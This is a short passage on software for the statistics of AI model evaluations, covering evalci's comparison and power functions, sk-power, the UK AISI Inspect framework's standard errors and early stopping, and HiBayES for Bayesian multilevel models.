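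Software such as Chandrahas's evalci can do these calculations. It reads a table with one row per case and model, and can import results from two common testing frameworks, lm-evaluation-harness and HELM. Its `compare` function tests a paired difference, `multi_compare` compares all pairs of models and corrects for the multiple comparisons, `cluster_ci` resamples whole clusters, and `power` estimates the number of cases needed. Resampling clusters is unreliable when there are few of them, so a test with ten users needs another method.

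The sk-power library, from Basile and colleagues, is designed for planning a test in advance.

Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework, runs the evaluation and keeps its logs. Miller found that Inspect's built-in function calculates the ordinary standard error correctly. Inspect can also skip cases or repeated attempts based on earlier results, but the user has to supply the stopping rule (UK AISI, *Early Stopping*). For tests with several levels of grouping and little data, *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) provides a framework for Bayesian models that estimate the variation at each level.
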